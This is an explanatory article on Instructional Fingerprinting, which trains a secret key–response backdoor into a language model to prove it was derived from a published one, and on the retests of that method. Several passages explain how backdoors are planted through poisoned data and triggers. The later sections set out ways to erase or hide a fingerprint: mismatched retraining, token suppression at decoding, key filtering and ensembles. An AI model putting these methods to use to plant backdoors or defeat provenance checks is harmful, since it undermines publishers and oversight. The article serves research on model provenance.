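# Instructional Fingerprinting: secret key–response pairs for proving who made a language model

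## What is Instructional Fingerprinting, and how does it work?

Instructional Fingerprinting is a method for testing whether one large language model derives from another. Before releasing a model, its publisher gives it a short round of extra training to answer a secret input, the fingerprint key, with a fixed output, the fingerprint response. If someone else's model later answers the same key with the same response, the publisher has evidence that it derives from the released model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented the method as a pilot study in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* and tested it on eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters.

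### The ownership problem

Training a language model from scratch costs far more than changing a finished one. Meta trained LLaMA, released in 2023, on 2,048 A100 graphics processors for 23 days. Once a publisher puts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) online, anyone can download them and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Publishers often allow this under a licence, and some licences forbid commercial use. A developer who dislikes the licence terms can fine-tune the model, rename it and present it as original work.

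Developers sometimes release a model without saying whose model they built it on. In March 2026 Cursor, a company whose code editor has more than a million daily users, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, while eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership, so the case does not prove that Cursor broke a licence. If the users' account is right, the discovery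 depended on leftover traces that a more careful developer might have removed. A fingerprint is a trace that the publisher puts in the model deliberately.

A publisher with white-box access to a suspect model has its weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, usually through a company's programming interface (API). Xu and colleagues consider black-box access more realistic, because someone hiding a model's origin has good reason to keep the weights private.

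With white-box access, the obvious test is to measure how far the suspect model's weights are from the publisher's. Xu and colleagues did this for LLaMA2 7B, using the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged over layers. Ten of the eleven derivatives were at distances below 94, including one at 0.687, and three unrelated models were between 115 and 145. But the remaining derivative, the mathematics model Llemma, was at 189, so no cut-off separates all the derivatives from the unrelated models. Distances between the models' internal activations overlapped more, with four derivatives farther from LLaMA2 7B than the nearest unrelated model was.

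### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint identifies a model, while a watermark, in the usual sense, identifies text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known watermarking method. Language models read and write in word pieces called tokens. Before the model writes each one, the system picks a random set of "green" tokens and nudges the model towards them. A statistical test can later detect the surplus of green tokens in a short passage. The test can show whether a particular model wrote the passage, but not whose weights another model started from.

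Some watermarks serve a purpose closer to fingerprinting. They mark an API's outputs so that its owner can recognise models made by distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Disputes over distillation are common. Wright (2026), in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*, reported in September 2026 that the Chinese robotics startup JoyIn had accused OpenAI of distilling its systems. An implanted fingerprint does not address such an accusation, because the distiller copies answers without using the model's weights, and ordinary answers would hardly ever contain the secret pair. Xu and colleagues ask instead, "is this model fine-tuned from my model?"

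The terminology in this field is unsettled. Several earlier papers on the fine-tuning question call their methods watermarks, including the two that Instructional Fingerprinting draws on most.

### Backdoors as proof of origin

Both of those papers use backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. A publisher can also plant one and use it as a mark of ownership, because a model developed independently should not react to the trigger.

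Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, did this for BERT, an encoder. An encoder turns text into a numerical representation, and users fine-tune it for tasks such as classifying reviews. The trigger was either a rare string such as "cf" or an unlikely run of common words, "green idea nose". They inserted the trigger into ordinary training texts and changed the labels of those texts to one fixed target. They then trained only the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token in the model, and copied it back into the model for release. A sentiment classifier later built from the model would label any text containing "green idea nose" as positive. For the three-word trigger, they also trained on correctly labelled texts containing only part of the phrase, so that "idea" alone would have no effect. To check a suspect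 model, they measured the share of triggered texts that received the target label and compared it with a threshold.

The weak point of Gu and colleagues' method is their assumption that the owner knows beforehand which tasks users will fine-tune for and can find a stand-in dataset for each.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *PLMmark*, removed the need for task labels. They trained an encoder to represent any text containing a trigger very differently from the same text without one. Any classifier a user builds on top of the encoder should then react oddly to the trigger. They also tied the triggers to the owner's identity. The owner signs a message with a private cryptographic key, a hash function turns the signature into a chain of numbers, and each number corresponds to a word in the model's vocabulary. However, checking a suspect model requires labelled data from its task, which its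 developer may refuse to share.

Xu and colleagues kept the central idea of proving ownership by checking whether a backdoor still works, and applied it to models that generate text. They assumed that the publisher controls the weights and training until release but has no control afterwards, including over the data and methods others use to fine-tune the model. They also set six criteria for a practical fingerprint: harmlessness (it does not damage ordinary performance), effectiveness (the model gives the response before release), persistence (the model still gives the response after someone else fine-tunes it), efficiency (implanting the fingerprint takes little training), reliability (publishers cannot easily make false ownership claims) and robustness (similar inputs do not trigger the fingerprint, and it tolerates different fine-tuning methods).

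Short triggers like "cf" worked badly on generative models. Xu and colleagues suspected that a few tokens give the model too little to form a firm association, especially when later fine-tuning can shift the representation of those tokens. Instructions looked more promising, since a model can learn to follow them in general from fairly few examples. Five of the six authors had also studied instruction-based attacks. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors with about 1,000 tokens of malicious instructions and got them to work more than 90% of the time on four common datasets. The backdoors also resisted further fine-tuning, which is what a publisher wants from a fingerprint.

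### Making a key and a response

The script that Xu and colleagues published starts with a list of three kinds of strings: phrases in classical Chinese, Japanese names of Pokémon such as ピカチュウ (Pikachu), and random tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary. For each key, it draws 8 to 15 strings with repeats allowed, joins them, and shuffles the characters. One resulting secret is several dozen characters long and begins 明葆使顺eee兹W山pTaモ. The script then adds the word FINGERPRINT as a minimal instruction. The secret and instruction together form the fingerprint key x. The fingerprint response y is ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog".

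The key is gibberish so that nobody types it by accident and the response should not turn up in ordinary use. Gibberish also gives a user who wants to find the key and train it away little to guess from. The full sequence is rare, but its individual tokens are less so. LLaMA's tokenizer breaks many Chinese characters into smaller pieces, and Xu and colleagues confirmed that these pieces occur in at least some of the datasets on which they later fine-tuned the models. Later training therefore alters the embeddings of the key's tokens.

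In most experiments the publisher makes ten keys, each with its own secret, and gives all ten the same response. Training on those ten pairs alone could make the model more likely to produce nonsense in general, so for every pair the publisher adds five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers from Flan, a public instruction collection. This gives 60 training examples in total. Xu and colleagues did not tune this ratio and acknowledge that another might work better. Training LLaMA2 13B on the 60 examples takes under a minute on a single A100. They estimated that the approach of Gu and colleagues would need 14,000 examples on a standard sentiment dataset and take 233 or 280 minutes (they give both figures). The publisher can also use just one pair, which reduces the training set to six examples.

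### Two templates, and what the model should learn

The Simple Template consists of only the secret and FINGERPRINT. The Dialogue Template puts the same kind of secret in a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The user asks the assistant to decrypt a message, gives the secret, and hints that this is a FINGERPRINT message. The assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is ハリネズミ. The ordinary examples used with this template come from a different instruction dataset, Evol-Instruct, whose format matches the template better.

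The difference appears at the first training step. Training loss measures how improbable the text is under the model being trained on it. Xu and colleagues saw the loss start above 3 with the Simple Template and at about 1 with the Dialogue Template. If the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% and 1 to about 37%. Learning more probable text requires smaller changes to the model's weights, and so disturbs the rest of the model less.

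The publisher also has to decide which part of each example counts towards the loss. Language models usually learn to predict every token of a text, which here means learning the joint probability of key and response, p(x, y). That probability splits in two:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, −log p(x) − log p(y | x), so training on p(x, y) minimises both terms together. The first term trains the model to predict the key itself, but the key is random, so the model can lower that term only by memorising noise. The fingerprint requires only the second term, which trains the model to produce ハリネズミ when given the key. The publisher can drop the first term by computing the loss on the response alone.

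Xu and colleagues first tried the joint version because work on extracting training data had shown how well models memorise text from their initial training. When they compared the two on LLaMA2 7B, training on p(y | x) consistently did less harm to ordinary performance and tended to make the fingerprint last longer. They conjecture that it lasts longer because later fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite a response that depends on the entire key. The opening tokens of a key appear in other text more often than the complete key does, so fine-tuning has more chances to overwrite what the model learned about those openings.

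### Three ways to implant the pair

Xu and colleagues tested three variants, which differ in the weights that the fingerprint training may change.

*Full fine-tuning*, the simplest variant, updates all weights. The model memorises the pairs well, but with the Simple Template it overfits to the nonsense text and its general performance drops. The Dialogue Template and the response-only loss mainly fix this problem.

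*Embeddings only* trains the table of token embeddings and freezes everything else. This method follows earlier work on encoders and was meant to disturb the model less. However, the embedding table alone has too little capacity to memorise the pairs reliably, and training it to do so damaged performance even more than full fine-tuning did.

The third variant adds the *F-Adapter*, a small private module applied to the token embeddings. Let E be the matrix of embeddings for an input, with one row of d numbers for each token. The F-Adapter replaces E with

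E + E·A·B

where A is a matrix of size d × d′, B is a matrix of size d′ × d, and d′ is much smaller than d. The original embeddings pass through unchanged, and the product E·A·B adds a correction to each. Splitting the correction into two thin matrices keeps it small. In LLaMA2 7B, d is 4,096, so a single full matrix would hold 16.8 million numbers; with a d′ of 16, to pick a value for illustration, A and B together hold about 131,000.

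During fingerprint training, the publisher updates the embedding table, A and B, and freezes all other weights. Because A and B do much of the memorising, the embedding table has to change only a little. The publisher then releases the slightly altered embeddings with the original other weights and keeps A, B and the keys private, though the response may be public. Without the F-Adapter, the released model does not react to the key. Xu and colleagues tested all eleven released models, and none gave the response until they put the F-Adapter back.

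| | Full fine-tuning | Embeddings only | F-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | all | token embeddings | token embeddings, plus A and B |
| Released | the trained model | the trained model | new embeddings with the original other weights |
| Kept private | keys | keys | keys, A and B |
| Access needed to check a suspect | black-box | black-box | white-box |

They also tried to implant the pair with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA reduced performance on one benchmark less than full fine-tuning or training only the embeddings did, but later fine-tuning erased the fingerprint more easily.

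All these variants require the publisher to act before release. Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, consider this a basic limit of any embedded signal, since nobody can add one to a model already in circulation.

### Checking a suspect model

If the fingerprint was added by full fine-tuning or by training only the embeddings, the publisher checks a suspect model by sending it each key xᵢ. The model counts as a derivative if it outputs y for every key. This check needs only API access.

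The F-Adapter check takes more steps. The publisher obtains the suspect's embedding table, looks up the embeddings of the key's tokens and applies A and B to them. It then runs the result through the remaining weights of its own original release and reads the output. The check doesn't use the suspect's attention layers or other inner weights. It does need white-box access, at least to the embedding table, so a developer can prevent the test by offering only an API.

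This design explains some of the variant's strength. LoRA usually adds matrices to the attention layers and leaves the embeddings unchanged. A suspect model made this way has exactly the embedding table that the publisher released, so the check cannot fail, because it repeats a calculation that succeeded before release. Full fine-tuning does change the embeddings, but Xu and colleagues argue that the complete key is so rare in anyone's data that its representation drifts very little. In either case, the check shows only that the embedding table came from the publisher, and concluding that the rest of the model did too requires a further inference.

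To score a check, Xu and colleagues adapted the measure of Gu and colleagues into the fingerprint success rate, the share of keys that still produce the right response:

fingerprint success rate = (number of keys xᵢ for which the model outputs y) / n

where n is the number of keys. Measured on the publisher's own model before release, it shows whether the implant worked. Measured on someone else's fine-tuned model, it shows whether the fingerprint persisted. The publisher claims the model if the rate reaches a threshold τ, which Xu and colleagues normally set at 100%. Under that rule a suspect that answers seven of ten keys correctly scores 70% and escapes the claim. A lower threshold would catch it, at the price of weaker evidence. With only one key the rate can be only 0% or 100%.

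The black-box check is harder when the model's output is random. By default, Xu and colleagues had the model pick its most probable token at every step, so the same key always gave the same output. But an API's operator may fix a positive temperature, which makes the model choose among likely tokens at random, so one failed attempt means little. For this case, the researchers set the temperature to 0.7, ran the same keys ten times, averaged the success rates, and tested statistically whether the true average was above 75%.

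## Does the fingerprint survive fine-tuning without harming the model?

In the original 2024 experiments, the best versions of the fingerprint survived fine-tuning almost perfectly and did not lower average benchmark scores. But when other researchers tried the method on newer models in 2025, ordinary fine-tuning usually erased the black-box version.

### The 2024 persistence tests

In the main experiment of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues fingerprinted eleven models and then fine-tuned them as later users might. They fine-tuned ten of the models separately on each of five instruction datasets: Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, with 52,000 examples each, and ShareGPT, NI v2 and Dolly 2, with 15,000 each. They fine-tuned the eleventh, Vicuna, once, on 73,000 ShareGPT conversations, which brought the total to 51 fine-tuned models. Each run went through its dataset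 three times, so a model that had learned its fingerprint from 60 examples then processed between about 45,000 and 219,000 others, counting repeats.

With the Simple Template, the F-Adapter variant kept a fingerprint success rate of 100% on every model after the users' training. The full fine-tuning variant averaged only 32% to 44% on the ten decoder models (the usual design for chatbots) and 78% on mT5, which has a separate encoder for its input. The variant that trains only the embeddings gave similar figures. Since the publisher normally claims a model only at 100%, most derivatives of the decoder models would have gone unclaimed with these two variants.

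Older backdoor triggers survived even less often. The rare string "cf" stopped working on all ten decoder models, and "green idea nose" had a success rate of 14% to 30% after full fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues also tried the word FINGERPRINT alone, without a secret. Its success rate after full fine-tuning was 32% to 40%, only slightly below the complete key's. Under the F-Adapter, however, the rate was 100% with the secret and 52% to 78% without it. On LLaMA2 7B, even a single complete key survived fine-tuning on all five datasets, while FINGERPRINT alone survived only two.

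The black-box results improved sharply with the Dialogue Template and the response-only loss. Xu and colleagues tested this version on LLaMA2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Amber 7B, fine-tuning each on three datasets. Eleven of the twelve derivatives scored 100%. The exception, Amber after Alpaca-GPT4, scored 75%, missing the threshold. At a temperature of 0.7, average rates ranged from 87.5% to 100%, and all twelve passed the statistical test for exceeding 75%. The score also stayed at 100% when users trained with LoRA or with LLaMA-Adapter, another method that trains small added parts.

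### What a score of 100% measures

The F-Adapter check uses only the suspect model's embedding table, so it cannot fail if the user trained with LoRA and left the embeddings unchanged. A score of 100% in that case is not evidence that the fingerprint survives training.

The 51 derivatives are a better test because in those models the users' training could also change the embeddings. The check could have failed on them, as the weaker results for the bare word FINGERPRINT show. But it doesn't account for any changes training made to the attention layers and other inner weights.

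The black-box score comes from the complete suspect model, so any change the user makes can lower it. That makes 100% a stronger result here, but it is based on only twelve derivatives of four models, compared with 51 derivatives of eleven.

### Effects on ordinary performance

The first full fine-tuning version overfitted to the nonsense text. Xu and colleagues found that it severely lowered the ten decoder models' average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

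They then compared the two better versions with the original models on 24 tasks, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. The F-Adapter variant had a negligible effect on the scores. On both LLaMA2 models, every score was the same to two decimal places before and after fingerprinting. This suggests that the released embeddings had hardly changed and that the private module held nearly all of the fingerprint.

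Full fine-tuning with the Dialogue Template raised all twelve averages (four models, each in three settings) by between 0.02 and 1.59 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary instructions mixed into the fingerprint training made the models better at following instructions. This is plausible, since all four were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. But if so, the gain did not come from the fingerprint and could hide a small loss caused by it. Training a second copy of each model on the ordinary examples alone would separate the two effects.

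The averages also hide some losses on individual tests. Amber's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 89.3 to 84.5 with no worked examples in the prompt. LLaMA2 7B's score on MultiRC, a reading test, fell from 49.7 to 43.3 with five examples.

### Accidental triggering and leaks

A fingerprinted model should give the fingerprint response only to its key. None of the twelve black-box derivatives gave the response to ordinary instructions, but some gave it to inputs resembling the key. After fine-tuning on Dolly, LLaMA2 13B gave the response to 35.7% of these similar inputs and LLaMA2 7B to 19.6%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca-GPT4, the same two models gave it to none, and the Mistral and Amber derivatives never did. The precision of the fingerprint therefore depends partly on later training that the publisher does not control. With the F-Adapter attached, 9.2% of similar inputs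 triggered the response, compared with none without it.

*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found much more accidental triggering. They fingerprinted four chat models with the full fine-tuning version and sent each one 500 random token sequences in the same form as a key. Vicuna 7B gave the fingerprint response to 83.4% of them, Llama 2 7B Chat to 65.6%, AmberChat to 24.8% and Gemma 7B to none. They tested the models before any further fine-tuning, so later training cannot be the cause.

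Cai and colleagues blame the dialogue around the secret, which they think can trigger the response by itself. Their other results only partly support this. When they trained the models on one key made of 2024-style strings, without any dialogue, Llama 2 and Gemma gave the response to every random input. Longer training may also have contributed, since training longer on a handful of pairs could teach a model to give the response to inputs that don't contain the key. Implanting the 2024 fingerprint took them 25 to 50 minutes per model, whereas Xu and colleagues report under a minute for a model of 13 billion parameters, though slower hardware could explain some of that difference.

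A model might also reveal the response without any key. To test this, Xu and colleagues had each of the four black-box models write 2,000 texts from an empty prompt. Three models never produced ハリネズミ. LLaMA2 7B produced it once, in a text that explained the Japanese word for hedgehog.

### Several fingerprints in one model

A company that fine-tunes a fingerprinted model may want to add its own fingerprint. Xu and colleagues simulated this on LLaMA2 7B by implanting three sets of keys one after another with the F-Adapter variant. Two sets used the same kinds of strings, the third used only random vocabulary tokens, and all three were paired with the same response. After users' fine-tuning, every key still produced that response.

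A second publisher can add a fingerprint without removing the first. The paper compares this to the MIT License, which lets people change and relicense software as long as they keep the original licence notice.

### Retests on newer models

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, ran the most detailed retest. Working at ETH Zurich, they used three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the eight keys in the dataset that Xu and colleagues had published and put them into each model's own chat format. (Eight keys would also account for Amber's 75% in 2024, a rate that ten keys cannot produce.)

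Their measure differs from the 2024 one. They counted a fingerprint as detected if at least one of the eight keys produced the exact response. They repeated this check five times and reported the share that succeeded, so 1.0 in the table means that all five succeeded.

| Change | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| System prompt: acknowledge the question, or reason first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
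| System prompt: advertise the company | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| System prompt: talk like a pirate, or discuss only weather | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning 20% of weights (Wanda) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning 20% of weights (SparseGPT) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Pruning 50% of weights (either method) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, LoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
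| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning on Dolly, LoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on Dolly, full | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, LoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, full | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning on French chats, LoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, did not harm the fingerprint. Gloaguen and colleagues list it in their abstract among the common deployment steps that memorised fingerprints often do not survive, but in their results it disabled only the other method they compared. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. The fingerprint survived pruning a fifth of the weights in Llama but mostly not in Qwen, and pruning half removed it in every case.

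A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator puts before the user's message. Of the harmless-looking prompts, one that told the model to reason first changed nothing, but one that told it to mention the company's name first hid the fingerprint on the two smaller models. The pirate and weather prompts, which the researchers designed to be difficult, hid it on all three models. These failures need not mean that a model has lost its fingerprint. A model that follows an instruction to talk like a pirate may reword the response so that it no longer matches exactly.

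Fine-tuning damaged the fingerprint most. On the two smaller models, the detection rate was never above 0.2 after fine-tuning, whichever dataset was used. Llama 3.1 8B retained its fingerprint more often, and full fine-tuning on Dolly left it detectable every time. In 2024 the fingerprint had survived LoRA in every case, but in these tests LoRA usually did at least as much damage as full fine-tuning.

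Other retests partly agree. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same one-in-eight rule on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and also detected the fingerprint at every temperature tested. *PREE* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B right after implanting, though it acknowledges in a footnote that its results differ from the original ones. The fingerprint is evidently easy to implant in newer models, and problems begin with later training.

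*EverTracer* (2025) and *CTCC* (2025) both report that Instructional Fingerprinting had a 0% success rate on LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 after further fine-tuning. The two papers describe their set-up in nearly the same words, so the results may not be independent. Both implanted the fingerprint with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and both suggest this as a possible cause. Xu and colleagues had already found in 2024 that fingerprints implanted with LoRA were easier to erase, which supports this explanation. The 0% is therefore weak evidence against the version Xu and colleagues recommended.

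All these retests appear in papers that propose a competing method, so the researchers had little reason to look for the settings that best suit the older method.

### Why random keys should persist

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect the fingerprint to survive better. They tested a simplified variant of the 2024 fingerprint on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The key was a string of random tokens, such as "bg char casinos nationally dresses", and the response was one random token.

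Nasery and colleagues first implanted 1,024 fingerprints at a time, with keys ranging from natural English to pure noise. Purely random keys lowered the model's benchmark average least, natural sentences lowered it more, and keys in between lowered it most. They explain that a random key is so far from any useful input that memorising it doesn't change the model's behaviour on useful tasks.

Random keys should also help the fingerprint survive later fine-tuning, which changes how a model treats inputs like those in the new training data. A string of random tokens resembles none of them. After two passes through Alpaca, random keys had survived better than natural English keys with random responses. Only 8.9% of the 1,024 fingerprints with English keys remained.

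Experiments with their own type of fingerprint, which uses natural English keys, support the same conclusion. Fingerprint survival fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples they trained on. Training on a mathematics dataset four times the size of Alpaca caused less forgetting. They hypothesize that mathematics problems interfere less because they resemble the keys less.

### What could explain the different results

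The amount of fine-tuning cannot explain the gap between the 2024 results and those of Gloaguen and colleagues. They fine-tuned for two passes over the Dolly dataset, compared with three in 2024, yet the fingerprint was still gone in most checks on the two smaller models.

The detection rule makes the gap look smaller than it is. A model that answers one key in eight passes their check, even though its success rate by the 2024 measure is only 12.5%. A zero in their table means all eight keys failed in all five checks. The rule does help explain why Nasery and colleagues got better results, since they required only one correct token, while Gloaguen and colleagues required the whole response.

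The models are a more likely cause. The 2024 black-box tests used base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues used newer, instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. The largest model Gloaguen and colleagues tested kept the fingerprint best, but when Nasery and colleagues tested 1,024 of their own fingerprints, smaller Llama models retained more. Gloaguen and colleagues mention, when discussing their own method, that small models tend to be sensitive to weight changes.

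According to *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model forgets the fingerprint because later training adjusts weights throughout the model and overwrites the link between key and response. How much it overwrites may depend on the template. The Dialogue Template puts the random secret inside a polite request to decrypt a message, and Gloaguen and colleagues put that request into the chat format the model uses for everything else. Instruction data in the same format shares much of the text around the key. By Nasery and colleagues' reasoning, this should make the fingerprint easier to overwrite.

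Two results don't fit that account well. In 2024 the Dialogue Template survived fine-tuning better than the bare secret, even though it looks more like ordinary text. In the ETH Zurich tests, fine-tuning on mathematics data damaged the fingerprint at least as much as fine-tuning on Dolly, although mathematics data has less in common with a request to decrypt a message. Because the retest changed the model, its prior training and the chat format together, it can't show which mattered most. Implanting the same keys in the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, then fine-tuning both on the same data, would isolate the effect of prior training.

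## Can someone who holds the model remove or hide the fingerprint?

Someone who holds the model can remove or hide the fingerprint, at least in the black-box version. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, attackers who knew how Instructional Fingerprinting works, but not the secret keys, made the publisher's check fail in nearly every case.

Ordinary fine-tuning can erase the fingerprint by accident, as the retests on newer models showed, but an attacker can choose a method designed to make the check fail. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who holds the model's weights, can study or change them, and sells access through an API. The attacker knows the published fingerprinting method, but not the random choices that produced the keys. The publisher can only send queries to the API.

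An attacker who holds the model can train it until it no longer gives the secret response to the key, or leave the fingerprint in the weights and stop the response from reaching the publisher.

### Removing the fingerprint by retraining

In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed fingerprints without knowing the keys or the responses. They shuffled a set of ordinary questions and answers so that each question had an unrelated answer, and trained the fingerprinted model on 300 of these mismatched pairs. They then trained it on 600 correctly matched pairs to repair the damage.

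The idea comes from an earlier method that removes backdoors by training on random wrong labels. According to the theory, a model forgets more when its current predictions differ more from the labels in the new training data. Wrong labels make that difference as large as possible, so the training can weaken even a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the version that Xu and colleagues recommended for black-box use, which uses the Dialogue Template and full fine-tuning. The fingerprint success rate fell from 100% to 0% on three 7B models and stayed at 0% after the repair. Ordinary training on 6,000 conversations left the rate at 100% on LLaMA2, so the mismatch mattered more than the amount of training. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on Mistral 7B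 and Qwen2.5 7B and also removed the fingerprint completely.

The claim that the attack preserves performance is less secure. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose on all three models:

| Model | With fingerprint | After mismatched training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 |
| AmberChat 7B | 4.26 | 25.2 | 9.10 |

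Final perplexity is 52% higher than the original for LLaMA2, 68% higher for Mistral and more than double for AmberChat, though Zhang and colleagues describe the final values as close to the original ones. Gentler training was enough to remove the two rival fingerprints they tested, and it left perplexity below its starting level.

The benchmark results look better. Zhang and colleagues report only slight losses on SuperGLUE and SciQ, although they plot the scores for this fingerprint without listing them. Both findings could be right, because these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can choose between given answers, which it may still do well after becoming worse at predicting running text. However, in another comparison in the same paper, LLaMA2's perplexity rises only from 4.62 to 4.72, and the paper does not explain why the comparisons differ. The evidence that the fingerprint can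 be removed is therefore strong, but the damage to the model could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

The researchers also had an advantage over a real attacker, because they adjusted the training to each type of fingerprint and used the keys to check whether it was gone. Without the keys, an attacker has to guess how much training is enough, and too much harms the model. Fu and colleagues make a similar objection. But the attacker may not need to remove the fingerprint completely. With a third as many mismatched pairs, about 40% of the keys still worked, which is already too few for a publisher who requires 100%.

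Zhang and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter on mismatched pairs, using a base model without a fingerprint. Merging this adapter into fingerprinted copies of the model removed the fingerprint, so one attacker could train the adapter and share it with others. But the attack requires a copy without the fingerprint, which a careful publisher would never have released.

### Hiding the response

Whoever runs the API controls the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, and can alter an answer before the publisher sees it. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes and identified three weaknesses that matter most here: the check looks for an exact string, the model is unusually confident of the fingerprint response, and the keys look unnatural. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of fingerprint checks that fail. They also measured how much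 of its average score on four benchmarks a model kept during the attack.

The strictest check requires the reply to begin with the exact fingerprint response, which in the Dialogue Template is a whole sentence ending in ハリネズミ. The API's operator can defeat this check by blocking the most probable first token, which forces the sentence to start differently. This worked every time in the tests.

If someone tries to hide the fingerprint by blocking its first token, the publisher can search for the keyword ハリネズミ anywhere in the reply. With this search, blocking the first token hid the fingerprint only about half the time on Llama 3.2 1B and almost 70% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B.

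The attack worked even this well partly because of how the fingerprint was trained. Nasery and colleagues used a version of the training that included lookalike messages with other random strings, to which the model learned to reply "I am sorry, this is a random message". These examples are meant to prevent accidental triggering, but they also taught the model an alternative reply. When the operator blocked the first word of the fingerprint response, the next most probable word was very often "I", and the model continued with the apology.

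Suppressing more of the likely tokens raised the attack success rate to 100%, even against the keyword check, and reduced benchmark performance by less than 5%. In another of the paper's examples, 12.5% of the fingerprints survived the strongest suppression. A publisher who requires a perfect score would still lose the claim, but one who accepts one correct answer in eight, as Gloaguen and colleagues did, might not.

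Blocking likely tokens for every customer would spoil many short factual answers, because the most probable first word is often the correct one. A model gives a memorised response a much higher probability than ordinary text, so the operator can block tokens only when their probability is unusually high. This leaves most customers' answers unchanged.

The publisher could make the fingerprint harder to spot by training the model to give the response with less confidence. But a harmless user might then erase the fingerprint through ordinary fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues, citing their own earlier tests, point out that models forget lower-confidence fingerprints more easily.

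### Keys that stand out

An operator can also refuse to answer messages that look like fingerprint keys. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method's keys have a perplexity of 1,048 under a Llama 3 model, compared with 14.57 for the family stories that *KinGuard* uses as its fingerprint. *ForgetMark* (2026) also lists vulnerability to filters that catch high-perplexity text as a weakness of such keys.

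It is less certain how well a filter would work on this method. Nasery and colleagues classed its keys as unnatural but tested their filter only on three other schemes, where it separated keys from real users' messages almost perfectly. The keys in one of those schemes have a perplexity above 11,000 in the *KinGuard* measurements, so they are much easier to spot than this method's keys. Users send code, typing errors and mixed languages, and a filter strict enough to catch the 2024 keys might block some of those messages.

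The word FINGERPRINT in every key is a simpler clue. Fu and colleagues tested an existing attack that prompts the model to reason about a request before answering. The attack suppressed this fingerprint every time on both models they tried, but had no effect on two rival fingerprints. They attribute the difference to explicit words such as FINGERPRINT in the key.

An attacker can also look for the response. Token forcing searches for fixed text that a model produces too readily, and in the *KinGuard* tests it exposed this method's response 100% of the time. In 2024, the response had hardly ever appeared in freely generated texts; a more systematic search may explain the difference. Because all the keys normally share one response, an attacker who finds it can block it for every key. If the publisher keeps the default response, ハリネズミ, the attacker doesn't need to search, because the word is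 in the published paper.

Damaging the incoming messages works less well. *KinGuard* randomly deleted 10% of each key's characters, and the fingerprint's success rate was still between 75% and 92.5%, depending on the model.

### Combining several models

An ensemble sends each query to several models and combines their answers. Fu and colleagues built ensembles of three, in which one model carried the fingerprint under test and the other two carried different fingerprints. They tried two ways of combining the answers:

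- *Token filtering* compares the next tokens that each model considers likely and generally keeps those that at least two models propose. The fingerprint response normally appears on only one model's list, so it drops out.
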